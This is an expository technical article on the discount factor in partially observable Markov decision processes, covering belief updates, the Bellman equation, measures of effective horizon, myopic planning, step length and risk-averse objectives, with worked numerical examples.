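# The discount factor in partially observable decision problems: how it sets the balance between near and distant reward

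## Decision problems with a hidden state and discounted reward

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the state of the world directly. At each step the agent picks an action, which earns a reward and changes the state, usually with some randomness. The reward is a number that measures how good the step was. The agent also receives an observation, which is evidence about the state but may fit several states equally well. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. In the usual form of the model, later rewards count for less, and the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less.

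Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, motivate the model with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. The robot sometimes fails to move when it tries to, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. After a while it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of a floor but not know whether the floor is the fourth or the seventh. It can act as if it were on the more likely floor, or spend time looking for a sign on the wall. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes problems with the same structure in machine maintenance, quality control and internal auditing.

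The model grew out of control theory and operations research. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and Striebel with the proof that a probability distribution over states can replace the agent's full history of actions and observations. At about the same time, Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Aoki formulated versions with a fixed number of steps. Sondik then worked on computing solutions. He and Smallwood gave an algorithm for a fixed number of steps in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), and he treated the discounted problem with no final step in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). The 1998 paper brought this work into artificial intelligence, where most planning systems had assumed that the agent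 knows its state.

### The parts of the model

Howard pictured a Markov decision process (MDP) as a frog jumping between lily pads. The pads are states, the jumps are actions, and the frog always knows which pad it is on. Monahan extends the picture to a partially observable MDP (POMDP) by covering the pond in fog, so that the frog cannot be sure which pad it is on.

A POMDP has the following parts:

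- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$, both finite in the basic version;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- rewards $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of observations $\Omega$, with observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
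- an initial belief $b_0$, a probability for each state before anything has happened;
- the discount factor γ.

The word "Markov" refers to the transitions, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Knowing earlier states and actions as well would not improve a prediction of the next state.

The agent knows every item on this list and is uncertain only about its current state. Its evidence about that state is the history, the record of its past actions and observations. Rewards are not part of this record. If the agent can see its rewards, the modeller has to include them in the observations, because they are also evidence about the state.

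Every action can both change the world and give the agent information, so there is no separate class of actions for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that even when a robot crashes into a wall, it learns that the corridor was a dead end.

### How a belief state changes

An agent that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Keeping track of the most probable state works better, but it discards the degree of uncertainty, and a lost robot should sometimes behave differently from a confident one. The standard solution is the belief state, the agent's probability distribution over hidden states given its past actions and observations. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new belief $b'$:

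$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum in the numerator is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after the action, before the new observation is taken into account. Multiplying by $O(s',a,o)$ gives more weight to states in which that observation was likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, where cell 3 is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands there, but the other three cells look identical. It can move EAST or WEST. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At the start the agent knows only that it is not on the goal, so it gives each of the other cells a probability of one third. It then moves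 EAST and does not see the goal.

| Cell | Belief at the start | After EAST, before looking | After seeing no goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

The middle column comes from the transition probabilities alone. For example, cell 2 gets 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300 from a successful move out of cell 1. The goal gets 0.300 from cell 2 and 0.033 from cell 4, where a failed move goes west. Seeing no goal then rules out cell 3, the goal cell. Dividing the remaining entries by their sum, 0.667, gives the last column. If the agent moves EAST a second time and still sees no goal, the same calculation gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the agent now believes it is probably in cell 4, against the eastern wall.

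### Why the belief can replace the history

A history grows with every step, but a belief over four cells always has four entries, and the agent loses nothing by keeping only the belief. *Introduction*, an online chapter on POMDPs, proves this for a fixed number of steps using three facts. The belief determines the expected reward of every action and the probability of every possible next observation, and the next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the new observation. The agent therefore has the same prospects after any two histories that end in the same belief.

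The proof works backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters and its expectation depends on the history only through the belief. On the step before, the immediate reward is added to the value of the next belief, and their expectations again depend only on the present belief. The same argument applies to every earlier step.

The chapter also shows that the belief depends on the actions the agent took but not on its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The terms for the agent's choices appear in both the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, so they cancel.

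*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, in the infinite-horizon discounted case, any policy that uses the full history, even a randomised one, earns the same expected discounted reward as some policy that depends only on the belief and possibly the time step. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the agent always knows its own belief.

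### The discounted objective

The agent's objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

$$V^{\pi}(b_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,b_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $t$ counts steps from the present, starting at 0, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. That reward has weight $\gamma^t$, so the present reward has weight 1, the next has weight γ, and the one after that has weight γ². The sum inside the brackets is the discounted return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of the first three steps and nothing afterwards gives a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

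The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the true starting state (drawn from $b_0$), the random transitions, and the observations, which influence the agent's later actions. The value function $V^{\pi}$ gives this expectation for every possible starting belief.

An alternative is to add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting. Kaelbling and colleagues find this inconvenient because the right number of steps is rarely known. They also interpret the discounted sum as the expected undiscounted total when the process ends with probability 1−γ after every step. The agent then survives to collect the reward at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so this total equals the discounted return of a process that never ends.

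### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The best achievable value from belief $b$, written $V^*(b)$, satisfies an equation named after Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming:

$$V^{*}(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V^{*}(b^{a}_{o}) \Big]$$

The term $r(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, the average of $R(s,a)$ weighted by the belief $b$. The term $b^a_o$ is the agent's belief after it takes action $a$ and observes $o$. In words, the value of a belief is the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the expected value of the next belief.

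The discount factor γ appears once in the Bellman equation, where it multiplies the expected value of the next belief. That value, $V^*$, is defined by the same equation, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ twice, and so on. The rule for updating beliefs does not contain γ. Two agents that differ only in their discount factors therefore hold the same beliefs after the same history, though they may value those beliefs differently and choose different actions.

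To apply the equation to the corridor, suppose the agent earns 1 on every step that it begins on the goal cell and 0 on every other step. From the starting belief, EAST and WEST both earn no immediate reward, and both land on the goal with probability one third. They differ in the belief that follows a miss. After EAST, a miss gives the belief (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450), from which the next move reaches the goal with probability 0.45 in either direction. After WEST, a miss gives (0.900, 0.050, 0, 0.050), so the agent is much surer of where it is, but its next move has only a 0.05 chance of reaching the goal. The difference in value between the two actions is therefore γ × 2/3 × the difference in $V^*$ between these two beliefs.

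Although $r(b,a)$ depends on the belief, Kaelbling and colleagues argue that it does not reward the agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. They reason that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the probabilities in the belief are the true chances of being in each state, and $r(b,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect. This argument holds only if the model is correct.

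### What a discount factor below 1 guarantees

Consider a policy that earns 1 on every step for ever and another that earns 2. Without discounting both totals are infinite, and the objective cannot tell them apart. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 10 and 20. In general, if no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the discounted return cannot exceed

$$R_{\max}\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

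which is finite for every γ below 1.

A γ below 1 also makes the Bellman equation solvable by value iteration. This method starts from any guess $V_0$, such as zero everywhere, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, uses the result as the next guess $V_1$, and repeats. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ at every belief. In one round, the immediate rewards are the same for both, and the expected values of the next belief differ by at most $d$. Multiplying by γ shrinks this gap to at most γd, and choosing the best action cannot widen it, so the update is a contraction. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) gives the proof for visible states, and the same steps work for beliefs. Every starting guess therefore converges to the equation's only solution, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Bringing the error below one hundredth of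 its initial size takes at most 44 rounds with γ = 0.9 and at most 459 with γ = 0.99.

Value iteration can stop before it converges exactly. *Speeding Up the Convergence of Value Iteration* (Zhang and Zhang, 2001) gives the usual rule, which is to stop once two successive value estimates differ by less than ε(1−γ)/2γ at every belief. The policy that acts on the latest estimate then falls short of the optimum by at most ε.

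Convergence holds in principle, but there are infinitely many beliefs, and *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that the Bellman equation over a continuum does not by itself provide a practical method of solution. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed that, with finitely many steps to go, the value of each complete plan is a linear function of the belief. The best value at each belief is then the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which a computer can store. The endless problem may require infinitely many, but a long enough finite problem approximates its value as closely as desired. Exact solutions remain out of reach for most large problems, which is why Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, replace the belief with a short window of recent history.

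The Bellman equation does not depend on the date, so the action that achieves the maximum depends only on the belief. Anjarlekar and colleagues state a theorem that, with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, some stationary policy, one that uses the belief and ignores the date, is optimal from every starting belief and needs no randomisation. This would not hold with a fixed deadline, since an agent on its last step has no reason to act for the sake of later reward. Under discounting, the agent's prospects from a given belief are the same at step 5 and at step 5,000. An agent with a stationary policy may still react differently to the same observation if its belief has changed. In the corridor, for example, "no goal" has a different meaning after the second move than after the first, because the belief has changed in between.

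### The return as a weighted average

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying the return by 1−γ gives the normalised form

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

in which the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.9 they are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The result is a weighted average of the rewards, on the same scale as a single reward: a policy that earns 2 on every step scores 2 whatever γ is. For any fixed γ the factor is the same for all policies and leaves their ranking unchanged. Its use is in comparing values across discount factors, since a raw return grows with γ even when the rewards stay the same.

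If a process ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then step $t$ is the last with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. This is also the weight of step $t$ in the normalised return, so the normalised return equals the expected reward on the final step. *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (2021) uses a similar process, which restarts from its initial distribution with probability $1-\gamma$ instead of ending. The long-run mean reward of the restarting process equals the normalised return of the original one.

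*Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) uses the normalised objective, which approaches the long-run average reward per step as γ approaches 1. For γ below 1, earlier rewards always get more weight than later ones. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the usual summary of how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

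## How much weight a discount factor gives to the future

For any γ between 0 and 1, the weight γ^t on a reward t steps ahead shrinks at every step but never reaches zero. Because there is no cutoff, any single number for how far ahead an agent looks only summarises how the weights decline. Three such numbers are common.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of all the weights, so a reward of 1 on every step for ever is worth as much as that many undiscounted rewards of 1. The half-life is the delay at which the weight has fallen to one half. Solving γ^h = 1/2 gives

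$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln\gamma}$$

The last measure is the delay after which the weight drops below 1%. This delay equals ln 100 / (−ln γ), rounded up to a whole step.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight below 1% after (steps) | Share of total weight within the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 90 | 64% |
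| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 63% |

The last column follows from dividing the sum of the first n weights, (1−γ^n)/(1−γ), by the total, 1/(1−γ), which gives a share of 1−γ^n. With γ = 0.9, the first 10 steps carry 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of the total weight, so more than a third lies beyond the effective horizon. As γ approaches 1, the share within the effective horizon approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

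The reward at step n has weight γ^n, which is also the share of the total weight that remains after n steps. Half of the total weight therefore comes before the half-life, and less than 1% remains after the 1% delay.

All three measures have a simple meaning if the process ends with probability 1−γ after each step. The effective horizon is then the mean number of steps the process lasts, and the half-life, rounded up, is the median. The process has less than a 1% chance of lasting longer than the 1% delay. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that the mean time remaining is the same at every step. Under other discounting rules, the horizon can grow with the agent's age.

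Authors do not agree on what to call these quantities, so the "horizon" for γ = 0.9 can be 7, 10, 19 or 44 steps. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses "effective horizon" only for the half-life and calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the number of steps after which at most a share ε of the weight remains, for a chosen tolerance ε. At ε = 1%, this is the 44 steps in the table. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) defines the horizon as the length of the undiscounted window with the same average delay. With γ = 0.9, the weighted average delay is 9 steps, the same as in an undiscounted window from step 0 to step 18, so the horizon is 19 steps.

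### What ignoring the distant future can cost

An agent that computes a plan has to stop somewhere. Suppose that every reward lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, and that the agent considers only the first n steps, ignoring the rewards at steps n, n+1 and so on. The ignored weights add up to

$$\gamma^n + \gamma^{n+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

Whatever happens later, the ignored part of the return must lie between this number times $R_{\min}$ and this number times $R_{\max}$. Now compare the plan that is best over the first n steps with the plan that is best overall. The second plan cannot do better over the first n steps, so its whole advantage must come afterwards:

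$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma^n\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10. Stopping at the effective horizon of 10 steps can give an error of up to 3.49, which is a poor guarantee. The error is at most 0.097 after 44 steps, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 66 steps. In the normalised form of the return, the factor 1/(1−γ) disappears, and the bound after n steps is γ^n times the range of rewards. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) instead defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps that keeps the error below a chosen level.

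An agent can also use the bound to decide when to stop comparing two plans. If one plan leads by more than the bound after n steps, later rewards cannot reverse the order. If the lead is smaller, later rewards may reverse it, and the plan that looks best over n steps may begin with the wrong action. The bound then guarantees only that the discounted loss from this mistake is small, and the loss could be very large by another standard. With γ = 0.9, giving up a reward of 1 on every step from step 44 onwards, forever, lowers the discounted return by only 0.097.

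The bound covers a single plan made at the start, but many agents compute a new n-step plan at every step and carry out only its first action. Each choice can be wrong by as much as the bound, so the discounted sum of the errors can reach the bound divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.9 and n = 44, the guarantee weakens from 0.097 to 0.97. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026), which analyses a planning algorithm for MDPs, allows for this by requiring the ignored tail to be smaller by a factor of about 1−γ. The extra depth is modest because γ^n shrinks exponentially. At γ = 0.9, a guarantee of 0.01 takes 88 steps instead of 66.

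Even 10 steps can be a lot to search in a POMDP, because the planner has to consider every action and every observation that might follow it. With two actions and two observations, the number of future beliefs grows fourfold per step, to about a million at depth 10 and about 3 × 10^26 at depth 44. Planners therefore usually put a rough estimate of the remaining value at the end of the search rather than zero. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) shows that if this estimate is wrong by at most ε at any belief, a search of depth D gives a value that is wrong by at most γ^D ε. With γ = 0.9 and an estimate within 1 of the truth, 10 steps of search reduce the error to at most 0.35. With zero in place of the estimate, the same accuracy would take 32 steps.

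### Three kinds of myopia

In the strict sense, a myopic agent has γ = 0. The second term of the Bellman equation disappears, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected immediate reward. It still updates its belief and uses it at the next step, but it never chooses an action for the sake of a later reward.

People also call an agent myopic when its γ is positive but so low that its effective horizon is short for the problem it faces. Such an agent gives later rewards a small but nonzero weight.

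A planner with a fixed cutoff gives no weight to rewards beyond it, though it may weight all earlier rewards equally. The table below shows how large a single later reward must be for each agent to prefer it to a reward of 1 now. The cutoff agent adds up the rewards at steps 0 to 9 without discounting.

| Delay of the later reward | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | Cutoff after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | no size is enough | more than 2 | more than 1 |
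| 9 steps | no size is enough | more than 512 | more than 1 |
| 10 steps | no size is enough | more than 1,024 | no size is enough |
| 20 steps | no size is enough | more than 1,048,576 | no size is enough |

The agent with γ = 0.5 gives far less weight than the cutoff agent to a reward 9 steps away, but more weight to one 10 steps away. Its effective horizon is only 2 steps, yet a large enough reward at step 20 still determines its choice. An agent with γ = 0.9 will give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 104 at step 44, where the weight is below 1%.

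To match a given reward now, a delayed reward must be larger by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay. If rewards have an upper limit, no single reward can outweigh the immediate one beyond a certain delay. A lasting stream of rewards can start later than a single reward of the same size and still outweigh the immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step from step 21 onwards is worth 0.9^21 × 10, or about 1.09, so the agent prefers it to a single reward of 1 now, even though the stream begins at more than twice the effective horizon. In choices like these, the agent's preference depends on whether γ is above or below a critical discount factor, which is different for each problem.

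Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 "can/will not plan farther than about 10-20 cycles ahead", where a cycle is one step. This fairly describes where most of the weight lies, since the half-life is 13.5 steps and the effective horizon is 20. But 36% of the weight lies beyond step 20, so the remark is too strong as a claim about what can influence the agent. Hutter makes the more careful point that any horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking 5 moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

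A cutoff that moves forward with the agent can also make it abandon its own plans. In an example from Hutter, an agent earns nothing until it first takes action b. If it first does so in cycle k, it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k, which is 0 in cycle 1, 1/2 in cycle 2, 2/3 in cycle 3 and so on. An agent that always considers only the current cycle and the next sees that the next cycle's reward is larger, so it plans to wait once and then take b. When the next cycle comes, it makes the same comparison and waits again, so it never collects a reward.

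A discounting agent with γ = 0.9 does not wait forever. In cycle 3, taking b immediately is worth 0.667, while waiting one cycle is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the agent waits. In cycle 4, taking b is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it takes b.

### The length of a step

A discount factor applies per step, so the horizon it sets in seconds or years depends on the length of a step. An agent with γ = 0.9 and steps of one second has an effective horizon of 10 seconds. If the designer halves the step length and keeps the same γ, the effective horizon is still 10 steps, but these now last only 5 seconds.

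To keep the same horizon in real time, two half-length steps together must discount as much as one full step did. The new factor is therefore the square root of the old one, √0.9 ≈ 0.949. More generally, if γ is the factor for one unit of time, a step of length δ needs the factor γ^δ. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) use this rule in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* for learning agents that act many times a second. They point out that with a fixed γ, the horizon in real time goes to zero as the steps get shorter.

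The square-root rule keeps the half-life at exactly 6.58 seconds in this example. It changes the effective horizon slightly, from 10 seconds to 9.74, because the sum of the weights depends on how finely the designer divides time. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode*, keep the effective horizon fixed instead. Their controllers adjust the fuel injection of a simulated engine at intervals Δt between 0.25 and 8 time units, and they set γ = 1 − Δt/10 so that the horizon is always 10 time units. This worked better in training than using one γ for all intervals. For short steps, this linear rule almost agrees with γ = 0.9^Δt, the general form of the square-root rule with a discount of 0.9 per time unit. At Δt = 0.25 the linear rule gives 0.975 and the general form gives 0.974, but at Δt = 8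 they give 0.2 and 0.43. If the step were as long as the horizon, the linear rule would give γ = 0, and the controller would count only the immediate reward.

Rewards may need adjusting too. If an agent earns reward at a constant rate per second, a half-second step should give half as much as a one-second step, so Tallec and colleagues multiply such rewards by the step length. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a small mismatch in the usual formula, which gives the first reward a weight of 1 even when that reward arrives at the end of the step. This changes no decision when steps are equal, because it multiplies every return by the same constant, but it can matter when they are unequal. For example, a first reward of 10 would get full weight whether the action took one second or five to produce it.

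Published figures for video-game agents show why both the step length and the measure need to be stated. OpenAI (2018) trained OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks, to play the game Dota 2. The networks observed every fourth frame at 30 frames a second, so a step lasted about 0.133 seconds. During training, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998, a half-life of 46 seconds, to 0.9997, a half-life of five minutes. It also gave a half-life of 46 seconds for the Atari agent that Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) trained with γ = 0.999. At that γ the half-life is 693 steps, about twice as many as at 0.998, so the equal times imply that the Atari steps were about half as long as those in Dota 2. The Atari paper, *Observe and Look Further*, describes the agent's horizon as 1,000 steps, which is a different measure from the half-life.

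A later paper on the Dota project, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), uses the effective horizon instead of the half-life and reports 180 seconds for γ = 0.9993. The equivalent half-life is only about 125 seconds, so a reader who compared the 180 seconds directly with the earlier half-life of five minutes would overestimate how far ahead this agent looked.

A game of Dota 2 lasts 45 minutes on average. With a half-life of five minutes, a win at the end has a weight of about 1/512 at the beginning. With a half-life of 46 seconds, the weight is below 10^−17, so only an astronomically large reward for winning could have influenced the opening moves. OpenAI mostly rewarded events that happen throughout the game, such as kills and gains in wealth, which gave the agent nearer rewards to pursue.

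## The discounted sum as a utility function that depends on time

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible course of events, and a rational agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. In a POMDP a course of events is a full sequence of states and actions. The discounted return is a utility function over such sequences:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} u_t(s_t,a_t), \qquad u_t(s,a)=\gamma^t R(s,a)$$

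Here $u_t$ is a time-dependent utility, so the same event is worth different amounts at different steps. With γ = 0.9, an event with a reward of 1 adds 1 to the total if it happens at step 0, 0.349 at step 10 and 0.122 at step 20.

Many other utility functions are possible. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable model of its environment, uses discounted rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to a wide class of utility functions over whole histories. Such a function might be high only if two events happen in a particular order within 100 steps. The discounted sum is simpler because each step contributes separately, and each step of delay shrinks that contribution by the same factor.

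### Putting the date into the state

A modeller can remove the discount factor from the objective without changing the problem, by moving it into the rewards. The new problem has these parts:

- Each state is a pair $(s,t)$, where $t$ is a clock that starts at 0.
- Action $a$ moves $(s,t)$ to $(s',t+1)$ with the old probability $T(s,a,s')$.
- The observations are the old ones. The clock adds no uncertainty, because the agent can count its own steps.
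- Action $a$ in state $(s,t)$ pays $\gamma^t R(s,a)$, and the agent maximises the plain sum of these payments.

Any policy produces the same sequences with the same probabilities in both problems, and each sequence has the same total. For example, if the rewards are 3, 5 and 2, with no reward afterwards, and γ = 0.9, the total in the original problem is 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 9.12. The rewards in the problem with the clock are 3, 4.5 and 1.62, which also add up to 9.12. Every policy therefore has the same value and the same distribution of returns in both problems. However, the new problem has infinitely many states, because the clock never stops.

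γ can describe either the agent's attitude to time or the way its rewards shrink over time, and the agent's behaviour cannot show which. Even without a clock, an observer who does not know the rewards cannot infer γ from optimal behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, for any reward function and discount factor in an MDP, the discount factor can be changed to any other value without changing the optimal policies or optimal values, if the reward function is changed to match.

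Suppose that an agent earns 0 in its starting state and can move to state A, which pays 1 on every step, or state B, which pays 2. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values of the starting state, A and B are 18, 10 and 20. With γ = 0.5, rewards of 8, 5 and 10 give the same optimal values, and moving to B is still best. But the value of moving to A rises from 9 to 13. This construction therefore preserves only the optimal values and the best choice, whereas the clock preserves the value of every policy.

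### Why the date drops out of the choice

Since the utility of an event depends on its date, one might expect the agent's choices to depend on the date too. To see why they do not, split the total utility at step $t$:

$$U = \underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k}_{\text{past}} \;+\; \gamma^t\,\underbrace{\left(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\right)}_{\text{return counted from step } t}$$

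The agent can no longer affect the past, so the first sum is the same for every continuation. (In a POMDP the agent may not know this sum, but its expectation given the history doesn't depend on what the agent does next.) The factor $\gamma^t$ is positive and also common to all continuations. Neither can change which continuation has the highest expected utility. If two continuations have returns of 6 and 5 counted from step 20, they add 0.729 and 0.608 to the utility measured from step 0, so the gap is smaller but the order is the same. The best action therefore depends on the belief and not on the time step, which is why a stationary policy can be optimal.

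A deadline is also a time-dependent utility, with $u_t = R$ before the deadline and 0 afterwards, but here the date affects the choice. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step in its basic form and 2 per step after an upgrade. On each step the agent can either run the machine or give up that step's reward to attempt the upgrade, which works half the time. With a deadline after 10 steps and no discounting, an agent that has not yet succeeded should keep trying while it has at least 4 steps left. With 3 steps left the options tie, and with fewer it should run the machine. With γ = 0.9 and no deadline, trying is worth 16.4 and running the machine for one more step before trying is worth 15.7. These values are the same at every date, so the agent keeps trying until it succeeds.

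The factor cancels only if it is common to all the options. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that receive a single reward of 1 at the end of an episode if they have met a goal. If every episode lasts $H$ steps, each success has weight $\gamma^H$, and maximising the discounted return also maximises the probability of success. If an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, earlier successes count for more. With γ = 0.9, a plan with a 60% chance of success at step 10 is worth 0.209, and a plan with a 90% chance at step 20 is worth 0.109. A designer who cares only about the probability of success can set γ = 1 here, because the episodes are finite.

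### Discounting as a chance that the process ends

γ can be interpreted as the chance that the process continues after each step. Kaelbling and colleagues pointed out that the discounted return equals the expected undiscounted total when the process ends with probability 1−γ after each step. A POMDP can include this ending by multiplying every transition probability by γ and sending the remaining 1−γ to an end state that gives no reward and that the agent recognises. While the process continues, the extra γ cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, so the agent has the same beliefs about the other states as before.

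Under the survival reading, the risk of ending is the same whatever the agent does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a constant γ may be inaccurate if ending depends on states or actions. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which it depends on actions. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the process before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, as in the normalised return for γ = 0.5. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1, and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. The extra risk in action 2 has to go into the transition probabilities, because a single γ cannot be right for both actions.

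*A Bayesian Derivation of Discounting* (2025), a blog post, argues that discounting should reflect whether the opportunity for reward survives, rather than whether the agent does. For example, a competitor may take a resource, or a path may close. The post therefore proposes a separate γ for each state and action, equal to the probability the agent assigns to the future reward still being available. In its example, an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a cave leads to a treasure worth 100 and a 40% chance that it is a dead end, so entering is worth 60.

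The arithmetic is right, but a POMDP already includes this uncertainty in the belief state, so putting it into γ as well would count it twice. The layout of the cave is also fixed, so if the treasure is ten steps away, the chance that it exists is still 60%, not 0.6^10. A constant γ represents a new risk on every step, which compounds.

An agent would also have trouble learning such a risk from its own experience, since it only observes steps that it survived. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true chance is. When γ is read as a survival probability, the modeller supplies the risk and the agent takes it as known.

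### When the agent cares about risk

Discounting and random ending can give the same expected return but different distributions of returns. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on every step, the discounted return is exactly 10. If the process instead has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the undiscounted total is 10 on average, but it is 1 with probability 10% and has a standard deviation of about 9.5. An agent that maximises the expected total is indifferent between the two, but a risk-averse agent, which values an uncertain return below its mean, prefers the certain 10.

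Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, study this difference with the entropic risk measure

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta X}\right]$$

The risk-adjusted value is close to the mean when β is near 0 and gives more weight to bad outcomes as β grows. The simplest example from Su and colleagues has one state, with a reward of −0.2 per step and γ = 0.9. The discounted return is certain to be −2, so its value is −2 for every β. If instead the process continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the mean total is still −2, but the risk-adjusted value falls to −2.68 at β = 0.25 and −6.06 at β = 0.5. Above about β = 0.53 it is minus infinity, because the penalty for a very long run grows faster than its probability shrinks. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor is the wrong way to model a random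 ending for a risk-averse agent.

Risk aversion can also bring the date back into the agent's choices. Let $c$ be the discounted reward already collected at step $t$ and $G$ the return counted from that step. Then

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[c+\gamma^t G] = c+\gamma^t\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^t}[G]$$

Past rewards still don't affect the choice, but $\gamma^t$ now also multiplies β, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as time passes. For example, an agent with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 might choose between a certain reward of 4 and an even chance of 10 or nothing, with no other rewards to come. Up to step 17 it takes the certain 4. From step 18 onwards, discounting makes these rewards so small in the original utility that it takes the gamble.

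Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove a general version of this result. For smooth, strictly increasing utility functions and bounded rewards, the agent's ranking of actions approaches that of a risk-neutral agent as the date advances. With many other attitudes to risk, past reward also matters, since an agent that has already collected a lot may be more willing to gamble. Moghimi and colleagues therefore add the date and a running total of past reward to the state, which is enough to compute an optimal plan backwards from a known final step.

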